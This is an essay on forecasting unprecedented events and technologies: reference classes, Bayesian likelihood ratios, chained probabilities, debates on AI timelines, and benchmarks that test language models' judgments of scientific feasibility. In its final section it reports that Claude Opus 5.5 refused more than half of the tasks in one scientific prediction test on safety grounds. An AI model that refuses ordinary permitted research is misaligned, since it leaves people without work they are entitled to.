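- Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would account for a good part of the speedup.
- In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. A survey of OpenAI's researchers implies a gain of about 1.3 times.
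- Faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon beat experts in other fields, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect.

The last objection matters most for a user who asks about superintelligence. METR measured the speed of research at one company, and drawing conclusions from that about AI that beats every kind of expert requires a further argument, which the report does not give.

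A good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. Someone who expects to say 60% next month should say 60% today, so a long run of changes in the same direction suggests that the forecaster has been reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspects that this happened with AI forecasts and says that many people were "fixing their failure to update previously". But he worries that some are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

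Past accuracy does not settle who is right. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-run risks. The AI Futures Project clearly overestimated the pace of progress, though its scenario was closer than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

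### Uniqueness bias and fat tails

Managers of large projects have assumed for decades that their projects were different from earlier ones, with poor results. An advisor told that new technology is different could make the same mistake, even though the people who were most wrong about AI had often relied on precedent.

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) uses the term "uniqueness bias" for the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as singular. New projects often use unusual technology or designs, which makes them look more different from other projects than they are. Managers who believe their project is unique see nothing to learn from other projects, and Flyvbjerg cites 2013 research in which they performed significantly worse than other managers. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that "our project is unique"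 is a mantra in the field and that many planners never think to look beyond their own project.

The finding does not prove that the belief causes the failures. A project with untested technology is both more likely to seem unique and more likely to go wrong, whatever its manager thinks. Either way, an advisor has reason to be cautious. When a founder says that past overruns are irrelevant because nobody has built this machine before, the novelty is itself a reason to expect schedule and budget problems.

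Overruns also have fat tails, which means extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would predict. In 2011 Flyvbjerg and his colleague Alexander Budzier reported on 1,471 information-technology projects. The average project cost 27% more than planned, but one in six overran its budget by an average of 200%. Together, the other projects must have come in slightly under budget.

An advisor that told a user to expect a 27% overrun would therefore be describing almost no one's experience. It would be more useful to say that the project will probably finish near its budget but has about a one-in-six chance of costing several times as much. Small reference classes can hide this danger. Ten projects drawn at random from such a population have a 16% chance of including no disaster at all:

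$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.16$$

### When to rely on precedent, trends or mechanisms

Precedent is most reliable when the causes of past results still apply, as they usually do for construction schedules. Public opinion and national employment depend on millions of people and rarely change much in a year. Anyone who predicts a sudden change in quantities like these should bear the burden of proof.

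A trend is the better starting point when something has been changing quickly and steadily, people have measured it often, and whatever drives it is still growing. AI benchmarks met these conditions in 2025. The forecaster still has to choose a scale on which the past looks roughly straight and decide how many years of it to use. If using the last two years leads to a very different result from using the last ten, the forecast should cover both, as with competing reference classes.

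Mechanisms matter most when a cause is about to change, because the effect can't yet appear in the record or the trend. In 2025, for example, the prospect of mass AI attempts on the Millennium problems was a good reason to discount the slow record of human mathematicians. But people can invent a mechanism for almost anything, and the 2022 forecasters surely had plausible reasons to expect cheap hydrogen. A proposed mechanism deserves more weight if it has already changed a measured quantity, and if its supporters can say what they expect to see within a year.

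Forecasters may need all three methods for one project. For the orbital data center, they can forecast the opening date mainly from precedent, launch prices from their trend, and the lifetime of chips under radiation from a mechanism that engineers can test.

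## Weighing the two kinds of evidence and answering the user

An advisor with both a base rate and a physical argument can combine them as in the taxi problem, using Bayes' rule to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose 2% of technologies proposed at some early stage eventually worked. The odds for a new proposal are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Its backers have a detailed design analysis, and such analyses were ten times as common among technologies that worked as among those that failed. The odds rise to 10 to 49:

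$$\frac{1}{49} \times 10 = \frac{10}{49} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10}{10 + 49} \approx 17\%$$

If the true ratio is three, the odds are only 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. A backer who would fund the project at 17% might refuse at 6%, so the source of the estimate of ten matters a great deal.

### Where a likelihood ratio comes from

The best source is a count of old proposals that includes the failures. Suppose a historian lists 1,000 proposals, of which 20 worked, and finds a design analysis for 16 of the 20 successes (80%) and for 78 of the 980 failures (8%), so the ratio is ten. Of the 94 proposals with an analysis, 16 worked, or 17% again.

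But failed projects leave fewer records. A bankrupt company rarely publishes its engineering notes, and few people write its history. If 261 of the failures had a design analysis and only 78 of those analyses survive, the true ratio is three and the true chance is 6%. Someone who studies only famous successes can't calculate a ratio, because they may find that 80% of the successes had a sound analysis but they don't know what share of the failures did.

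Most questions have no such archive, but an advisor can still ask how often failed ideas come with arguments this convincing. If one in ten does, the argument can multiply the odds of success by at most ten, however rigorous it looks, because no more than 100% of successful ideas can have one. This limit reflects the same chance of a hidden flaw that Ord and colleagues included in their formula.

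Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose 60% of the technologies that worked had a prototype within ten years, compared with 20% of those that failed. Then 40% of the successes and 80% of the failures had no prototype by that point, a likelihood ratio of one half. If the proposal with odds of 10 to 49 has no prototype after ten years, its odds halve and its chance of working falls from 17% to 9%.

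Multiplying the odds by several ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Two design analyses that would each triple the odds alone do not multiply them by nine together if the second team copied the first team's figures.

### When the record and the mechanism overlap

A base rate stops mattering when someone has directly checked whether its cause is present. Suppose one in ten bridges of a certain design has collapsed, always because of the same faulty bolt. An engineer who finds that a new bridge uses a different bolt can ignore the 10%. Perpetual motion machines are similar, because conservation of energy explains all the past failures. Once an advisor establishes that a device would break that law, another thousand failures would hardly change the answer.

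The mechanism usually explains only part of the historical record. A test showing that radiators can cool AI chips in orbit would remove one reason for an orbital data center to fail, but it could still fail because of launch delays or lack of money.

The two kinds of evidence can also overlap, which can lead an advisor to count the same fact twice. Suppose the 2% came from projects that a government agency funded after its physicists had rejected everything that broke a known law. Every project in the class is then physically possible as far as anyone knows, so the fact that no known law forbids this one has a likelihood ratio of one, and the advisor should leave the 2% unchanged. Double counting can also make an estimate too low. The difficulty of building space hardware has already lowered the success rate of past space projects, so an advisor that starts from that rate should not subtract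 more for the same difficulty. An adjustment is justified only if this project differs from typical members of the class.

A comment on *Outside view as the main debiasing technique* points out that every outside view contains an inside view, because people need some model of how things work before they can sort cases into reference classes. For example, someone who classes an orbital data center with satellites rather than with data centers has already assumed that launch and radiation will matter more than finding customers.

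### Multiplying steps

When no reference class fits, forecasters often break an outcome into steps and multiply the probabilities of each. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%.

Trump won, but a single surprise can't show that 2% was wrong. *Multiple stage fallacy*, which sets out an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has better evidence. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so each later probability should assume success at the earlier stages:

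$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports.

Treating dependent events as independent can cause a large error. For example, a jar might contain balls that are all red, all green or all blue, with each color equally likely. The chance that ten draws are all blue is one in three, because all the balls are the same color, but someone who treats the draws as independent would calculate one in 59,049.

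In a murder case, a pediatrician wrongly treated two crib deaths in the same family as independent. He put the chance of one crib death in a family like the Clarks at one in 8,500, and squared it to get one in 73 million for two. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains that crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings, so a second death was more likely than the first.

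Yudkowsky identifies other ways that multiplying steps makes an estimate too low. It may be possible to skip a step. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the last stage. People also hesitate to give very high probabilities, and the effect compounds with each step. Ten steps at 97% each give 74%, but ten at 80% give only 11%. A skeptic can lower the result further by listing more steps.

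Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method, and cited as a bad example Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had been high enough. He added that businesses successfully predict sales by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each step of a purchase. The sales example is a good defense of multiplying rates measured on real customers, but nobody has any data on revival.

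*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the opposite error of failing to multiply when the steps are independent, much as planners overlook how small hazards add up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing alternatives can mislead too. Ten independent routes to a goal, each with a 10% chance, give a 65% chance that at least one works. But if all ten need the same undiscovered material, the chance that any works can't exceed the chance that the material exists.

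An advisor can guard against these errors by estimating the outcome both directly and step by step. If the two estimates differ widely, it should look for the step that caused the difference before reporting either.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

People who forecast AI have argued for about two decades over how far precedent should limit reasoning about mechanisms. Robin Hanson, an economist who studied growth modes, relies heavily on precedent. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that economists "often offer insightful forecasts about unprecedented situations". In a 2008 post, he warned that people usually justify departing from the record by explaining why their case is exceptional, as investors did during the dot-com boom. He told readers to expect the same excuses about the next jump in growth.

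The research on uniqueness bias supports that warning for ordinary projects, but testing it for radical changes would need a different record. A contributor to a 2005 mailing-list discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, proposed collecting every case in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing before resembled it, then counting how often the event happened. Another objected that if the reference class isn't obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'". The count would still give an advisor a useful starting probability for such predictions, but it could not support a forecast as precise as Hanson's own of how fast the economy would double in the next growth mode.

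Yudkowsky attacks this use of precedent in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that the outside view works for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. An observer can ignore a student's reasons for optimism because each new essay is similar to the earlier ones. He argues that the arrival of AI that improves itself does not belong to any class of events people have already observed.

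Yudkowsky calls disputes over which past cases to compare an event with "reference class tennis". One writer on the forum LessWrong grouped self-improving AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would group it with the origin of life and the start of human design, which would make forecasts of business as usual look absurdly cautious. Whatever happened, someone could say afterward that their class had been the right one.

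Yudkowsky's alternative is the "weak inside view", which uses causes to make only vague predictions. Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depends partly on how fast engineers think. Yudkowsky therefore expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster did the engineering, but he would not say by how much. One critic replied that engineers already use computers to design chips, and that each generation of chips needs more computer help just to keep the same pace.

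Hanson thought the attack was unfair, because he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments about mechanisms. He described the two views as ends of a continuum and said the real question was how well grounded each side's concepts were. He asked for the track record of people who had reasoned with terms such as "self-improving".

Yudkowsky is right that neither farming nor the origin of life can settle a question about AI. But reference class tennis is less of a problem if an advisor reports several classes and how much their estimates differ. The weak inside view is harder to test, because a prediction with no date or probability is hard to prove wrong. The weak inside view can still show which way to adjust a base rate, as it could have for the Millennium problems in 2025. But a user who wanted to know the chance of a solution by 2030 would still have needed a number.

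### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster, once recommended using the outside view far more. In *Taboo “Outside View”* he says people should stop using the phrase. He found people using it for eight different things, including reference classes, trends, expert surveys, gut feelings about what is likely and the sense that an idea is too weird to be true. He put one well-known model of AI timelines on both his "outside view" and "inside view" lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation of reference classes.

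Kokotajlo quotes someone who said that the outside view is essential for understanding an AI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He replies that this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs.

He also criticizes the common habit of averaging an outside view and an inside view with weights chosen by intuition, which he says the research on superforecasters doesn't recommend. If the base rate is 2% and a project's backers say 90%, a simple average gives 46%, while Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of ten gives 17%.

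A reviewer of the post replied that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that the distinction had often helped him reach accurate beliefs. He preferred a milder rule, which is to consider saying something more specific. Another reader kept both terms because "outside view" covers reasoning from patterns and "inside view" covers reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder rule sensible but stood by his proposal to ban the phrase "outside view". The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, and an advisor doesn't need to settle the matter, because "Of 40 similar projects, 12 finished on time" is more useful to a user than "the outside view is pessimistic" in either case.

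### Slow institutions and bold adopters

Precedent may show that a technology will take decades to change much, even if it works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish new AI methods from products that use them and from adoption of those products, and they expect adoption to determine how quickly AI has an effect. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

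They also cite the health software company Epic, whose tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give institutions good reason to move slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy software, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. AI companies can use their own models immediately. The AI Futures Project expects this to start a cycle of self-improvement that electricity never had. If that happens, electricity is the wrong reference class.

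Surveys now allow a partial test. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of American adults using AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers uses it. But fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and workers' reported time savings rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of their hours.

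Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, and overall faster than either the computer or the internet. The small time savings still fit the electricity precedent well. This evidence does not settle the question, because the surveys do not measure AI research inside AI companies, where self-improvement would begin.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. That may be true of the choice between starting from electricity and starting from self-improvement. But the two sides also disagree about how quickly people will use AI for serious work, and surveys can measure that.

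In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organizational change will limit the effects. They also say that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, the next question is whether trials could be faster. An advisor that predicts slow adoption should therefore name the rule or habit responsible, since people may change it.

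### Hume, Price and reports of the unprecedented

Users often ask about a report that something unprecedented has already happened. The philosopher David Hume discussed the extreme case in "Of Miracles" (1748), where he argued that a miracle breaks a law of nature, which uniform experience supports. A sensible person should therefore accept testimony of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Hume also described an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe in it. He thought the prince had "reasoned justly", although he was wrong, because something so unlike his experience required very strong testimony.

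Richard Price, the minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work after Bayes died, replied in *Four Dissertations* (1767) that an unbroken record, however long, never makes an exception impossible. He also pointed out that people rightly believe reports of extremely improbable events. For example, readers accept a newspaper's report of the winning lottery ticket even though the odds against that ticket were enormous.

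The likelihood ratio explains why a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number is believable, even though any given number was unlikely to win. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time. If it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the other numbers, so the chance that it would wrongly print ticket 7,342 is only about one in 100 million. The newspaper is therefore about 99 million times more likely to print 7,342 if that ticket won than if it lost, so the report raises the probability that it won from one in a million to about 99%.

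Reports of miracles are different because errors and lies tend to produce the same few stories. Suppose a miracle also has a one-in-a-million chance, and witnesses would report it 99% of the time if it happened and 1% of the time if it didn't. A report is then only 99 times as likely if the miracle happened than if it didn't, so it raises the chance that the miracle happened to about one in 10,000. Hume recognized this problem when he wrote about people's love of surprise and wonder.

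So Price was right that improbability alone is no reason to reject a report, and Hume was right to ask how easily a false one could arise. The LK-99 announcement had a modest likelihood ratio because an impurity could produce the same readings. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also unprecedented, but it came with computer checks that a false proof would almost never pass, so passing them had a likelihood ratio large enough to overcome almost any prior doubt.

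### Numbers, words and stakes

Once the advisor has a probability, it has to communicate it, and words alone do this badly. *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* (2026) pools several studies of how people interpret such words:

| Phrase | Average interpretation |
|---|---|
| Somewhat unlikely | 31% |
| Fairly unlikely | 25% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 12% |

These figures are rough because the pooled studies used different methods, but an advisor that calls a 1% chance "very unlikely" may lead a typical reader to imagine a chance about twelve times too high. Individual readers also differ from the average. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that a word's meaning varies with the context and with the reader's expertise and prior beliefs. It gave 11 probability expressions to 19 language models and found that the models varied most on "possible", which has no stable numerical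 meaning for people either. "Possible" is especially risky in an answer about feasibility because it can mean either that no law forbids something or that it has a decent chance of happening. An advisor should give a number and use words only to explain it.

The stakes should affect what the user does, but not the advisor's probability estimate. Suppose a city faces a 2% chance this year of a flood that would cause $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so a temporary barrier that costs $3 million and would prevent the damage is worth buying. An investor with the same 2% chance of getting back ten times their money, and otherwise nothing, should not invest, because the expected loss is 80 cents of each dollar.

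If an advisor told the city 20% just to make sure it acts, the same calculation would justify spending up to $100 million on the barrier. Rabi handled this better with Fermi, accepting the 10% and arguing only about what it meant.

High stakes also justify more checking. The difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance may not matter to someone who is just curious, but it raises the city's expected loss from $500,000 to $5 million, which determines whether the barrier is worth its price.

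### Two model answers

A good answer about an unprecedented outcome should contain the following:

- separate verdicts on physical law, engineering and timing
- the reference class behind the estimate, and a reasonable alternative
- the strongest physical consideration on each side
- a probability with a range
- the evidence that would change the probability, and by roughly how much

Suppose an investor asks in December 2026 whether a one-megawatt data center in orbit is feasible, and whether one will be running by the end of 2030. An advisor could answer:

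> Known physical laws permit an AI data center in orbit, since sunlight can power the chips and radiators can shed their heat into space. Engineers could probably build one with known methods (about 80%). The best argument for this is that it needs only about 5,640 square meters of solar panels and 2,500 of radiators, and both technologies already work in orbit. The best argument against it is that nobody has shown that a large group of AI chips can survive there for years without repairs. The chance that one will be running by the end of 2030 is about 10%, and anything from 3% to 30% is defensible. About 38% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead have come true roughly on time. Very ambitious research goals succeed much less often, perhaps 1% of the time per year, which would give 4%. This project seems closer to the second group, because it needs some 40 tonnes of hardware in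 orbit and launch prices are still too high for it to compete with data centers on the ground. If a 100-kilowatt version ran for a year without serious failures, the estimate would rise to about 25%. If nobody has ordered the main hardware by the end of 2028, it would fall to about 2%. At 10%, you would need a payoff of more than ten times your money, and a working data center may still not make a profit.

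The areas and the mass come from Turyshev's calculations, the 38% from Fye and colleagues, and the 1% from the top of Davidson's range. The 80% and the 10% are judgments. An investor who thinks the first reference class fits better would have a higher estimate. The increase from 10% to 25% assumes that a successful test would triple the odds.

An answer about perpetual motion needs less detail, because the first verdict settles the other two. A range would do harm by suggesting that the machine had some real chance. Suppose someone asks whether to invest $20,000 in a magnet motor that, according to its inventor, can power a house forever without fuel:

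> No, the motor cannot do this, and better engineering or more time will not help. It would have to put out energy without taking any in, which would violate conservation of energy, a law that has held in every test for well over a century. Earlier machines of this kind failed too, but the law alone is enough to rule this one out. The motor may still turn during a demonstration, because a hidden battery could drive it for hours, and changes in air pressure or temperature could drive a small device for years. An independent laboratory could test it by sealing it in a room at constant temperature and pressure, with no wires leading in, and measuring its output. To pass, it would have to deliver more energy than its own weight in gasoline contains, about 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A 20-kilogram motor producing one kilowatt would need about 11 days to do that. I would not pay anything unless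 it passes and a second laboratory gets the same result.

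## How language models judge the feasibility of scientific claims

Language models' judgments of what is achievable are hard to test because nobody yet knows the answers to open questions. Researchers therefore take a published result, show the model only earlier literature, and ask it whether the result is achievable. The question has no direct precedent in that literature, but the researchers know the answer.

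### Claims taken from papers

Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) built *MATTER-OF-FACT*, a test of feasibility judgments with 8,400 claims about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. They had a language model read 500 papers and write claims in pairs, one that the paper supports and one that is false or infeasible. Half of the claims are therefore true, and guessing scores 50%. A materials scientist checked 100 claims against the papers and agreed with 93 of the labels at first, and with 99 after seeing the model's explanations.

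Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the best score, 72%, after seeing 20 worked examples. When o4-mini could read the source paper, it scored 96%, so the claims themselves were clear enough. Models scored 11 to 19 points lower on claims that contained specific numbers than on the others. Letting the models write and run a short simulation lowered their scores, though each got only one attempt and ten minutes of computing.

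All three models in the test are now superseded. Their errors are still interesting because of what happened when the researchers added precedent.

### Adding the earlier literature

Along with the worked examples, Jansen and colleagues gave the models the 20 most relevant passages they could find in earlier papers. The table shows each model's results with and without these passages.

| Model | True claims recognized | False claims recognized | Overall accuracy |
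|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 71% → 60% | 70% → 82% | 71% → 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87% → 64% | 56% → 77% | 72% → 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% → 82% | 75% → 55% | 66% → 68% |

When given passages from the literature, o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 wrongly rejected more claims and wrongly accepted fewer, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the passages mainly affected how readily the models accepted claims and did little to help them tell true claims from false ones.

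Without the literature, Sonnet 3.7 was 4.3 times as likely to label a false claim infeasible as a true one (56% against 13%). With the literature, the ratio was 2.1, so a single "infeasible" answer was weaker evidence that the claim was false.

One possible explanation is that the models took missing precedent as evidence against a claim. Earlier papers contained neither the true claims, which were new results, nor the false ones, so a failed search has a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely affect the answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a search can also miss a supporting paper that is badly indexed or uses unexpected terms.

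The results also fit other explanations. Some passages may have contained measurements that contradicted the false claims, although this alone would not make a model reject more true ones. Or almost any change to the prompt may affect how readily a model accepts claims. Adding worked examples without any literature cut GPT-4o-mini's recognition of true claims from 89% to 58%. Missing precedent also can't explain why GPT-4o-mini accepted more claims when given the passages. Perhaps it treated papers as support merely because they were on the same topic.

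Missing precedent is a plausible reason that two old models wrongly dismissed claims, but the experiment does not establish it. Researchers could test it by comparing relevant passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, and by counting how often the models' explanations mention a lack of precedent.

A model this limited could still help a laboratory choose experiments. Jansen and colleagues consider a system that generates hypotheses, only 1% of which are true. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, o4-mini with access to the literature would approve six of the ten true ones and about 178 of the 990 false ones. A laboratory that tested only the approved hypotheses would run 82% fewer experiments and miss four discoveries. But only about 3% of the approved hypotheses would be true, so an AI advisor with the same accuracy should not tell a user that an approved idea will probably work.

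### Experiments without results

Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, used claims from the same collection to test what kind of evidence helps. They gave five models each claim alone, or with a description of the source paper's experiments, a summary of its results, or both. One claim is that adding germanium to a certain superconductor raises the temperature at which it superconducts from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. According to the description of the experiments, researchers made samples with different amounts of germanium and measured them. Only the results show that the temperature did not rise.

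| Evidence shown | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| Half of the experiments, no results | 67% | 48% | 55% |
| All of the experiments, no results | 70% | 53% | 57% |
| All of the results, no experiments | 66% | 66% | 66% |

A description of an experiment gives very little information about its result, so accuracy should have stayed about the same. It did for GPT-5.1, but the other four models became less accurate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than guessing. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models respond to the overlap in topic between a claim and an experiment, and rely too heavily on whatever partial information they have.

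The models probably erred toward accepting false claims. In a second collection, where the literature supports every claim, the same kind of description raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 98%. A model that accepts more claims would score higher on that collection but lower on one where half the claims are false. Training data may contribute to this bias. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) notes that models learn mostly from statements of what is the case, since journals publish few null results. An AI advisor could make the same mistake by accepting the claims of a founder who describes an impressive testing program but has no results yet.

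The results helped surprisingly little, given that o4-mini had scored 96% with the whole paper. The summaries contained at most five short results and may have omitted the detail that decided the claim. The study is therefore better evidence that partial information can mislead a model than that results are of little use.

### Claims written by experts

In *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) object that a language model supplied the labels in the earlier test and that only a generalist checked a sample of them. They recruited ten specialists, who wrote 197 new claims in materials science and rated each from −2 (95% confident it is infeasible) to +2 (95% confident it is feasible). A claim counts as feasible if a skilled team with enough resources could achieve it using current science and technology.

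A second specialist then rated each claim. Agreement between the two specialists was 0.56 at first on a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Where one specialist leaned toward feasible and the other toward infeasible, the claim's author could reword the claim or change the score, and agreement rose to 0.74. Specialists therefore disagree noticeably about feasibility even when they know the field and have clarified the question.

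One claim says that researchers have made an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum that superconducts at up to 5.18 kelvin. Precedent makes this sound reasonable. The alloy supposedly has the A15 crystal structure, which many known superconductors share, and 5.18 kelvin is not a high temperature for one. But the specialist rated the claim −2 because of a physical argument:

1. In a conventional superconductor, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, which carry the current.
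2. Magnetic fluctuations break these pairs.
3. Iron, cobalt and nickel are all magnetic at this temperature.
4. They could make up as much as 80% of the alloy, so superconductivity is very unlikely to survive.

The argument depends on the alloy being a conventional superconductor and the three metals staying magnetic in it. Some iron compounds superconduct by another mechanism, so 95% confidence that the claim is false is more appropriate than calling it impossible.

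The specialists could also use precedent to support a claim. One claim was that an aluminum alloy containing tiny particles can keep its crystal grains to 10 microns or less while it is stretched to several times its length. It received +2 because commercial alloys already have grains that small, and there is no reason to expect the particles to enlarge them. Under the grading rules, a single good reason is enough to show that a claim is infeasible, but an argument that it is feasible must cover every crucial part. The specialists found new infeasible claims much easier to write than feasible ones, which is a problem for anyone who needs feasible examples for training.

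OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 rated the claims without searching the web. The newer models agreed more closely with the specialists, but none of the three agreed with them as closely as the specialists agreed with one another. Each model gave similar ratings when asked again, so random variation explains little of the gap. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Newer models and other sciences

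*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended rewinding to 4,760 advances in eight disciplines. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 chose the correct mechanism from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 53%.

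In one case GPT-5.4 explicitly relied on precedent. It was asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that certain drugs strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl without adding to their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because "the base rate for this exact finding" was low, but researchers did show it. A low starting probability is reasonable for any finding that specific. However, GPT-5.4 answered yes to an altered version in which the drugs do not strengthen the painkilling effect. It also leaned toward yes across the test, while most of the other models leaned toward no, so this answer is not evidence of a general habit of dismissing new findings.

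The scores near 50% may make the models look worse than they are. To create false claims, Wu and colleagues changed true ones until the paper's abstract no longer directly supported them, but the new claims could still be true. One abstract reports that interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of the oxide beneath them. The answer key marks as false the altered claim that this holds for particles smaller than 2 nanometers, although the abstract does not rule it out. Even with unrestricted web search, GPT-5.4 scored only 60%. It may have missed small changes in wording, but some of the answers counted as errors were probably correct.

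All the models also predicted advances too late, with median errors from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. This is partly due to the test's design, which included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a well-calibrated forecaster who allowed for delays would have been late on average.

Older literature again helped little with new questions. GPT-5.4 scored 53% without a search and 49% when it could search only older sources, a small difference for a sample of 123 advances, all made after its training data ended. When people and GPT-4o were given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 52.5%. But GPT-4o is an old model, and some participants may have partly remembered news of the advances.

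An advisor also has to know when reasoning alone can settle a question. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 14% to 26% correctly, and the experts about 20%. Both groups also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave. The models did score higher on the questions that the experts considered predictable, but their own ratings did not reflect this difference.

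*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, covered twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had up to eight hours to search, calculate and rank a set of experiments by their measured results. Average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.48, on a scale where a random ranking averages 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Opus 5.5 scored highest, though it refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds.

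The models often predicted that a result would steadily rise or fall with a condition such as temperature or concentration. A quarter of their rankings followed such a condition almost exactly, compared with 11% of the real results. Tu and colleagues had avoided experiments with simple trends, so this rule of thumb probably works better in ordinary laboratory work. The models' rankings also resembled one another (0.52) more than they resembled the measurements (0.33), so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

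The models' physical reasoning worked well for some properties and failed for others. On a set of unpublished battery electrolytes, every model scored at least 0.89 when ranking how well the liquids conduct ions. For many of the same liquids, no model scored above 0.07 when ranking the range of voltages they can withstand. Tu and colleagues found that weak answers often came from calculating a convenient quantity that did not determine the result, much as Newcomb's arithmetic was correct but applied to the wrong aircraft. More computation did not help GPT-6 Astra, which scored no better at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, although it typically ran almost five times as long.

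### Large technologies and distant dates

Nearly all of these questions concern a single laboratory result, usually published within a year or two of the evidence the model could use. The feasibility of an orbital data center also depends on launch prices, customers and whether thousands of parts can work together for years. None of the tests measures how well a model judges projects of that kind. The specialists' definition of feasibility assumes enough resources, which large projects often lack.

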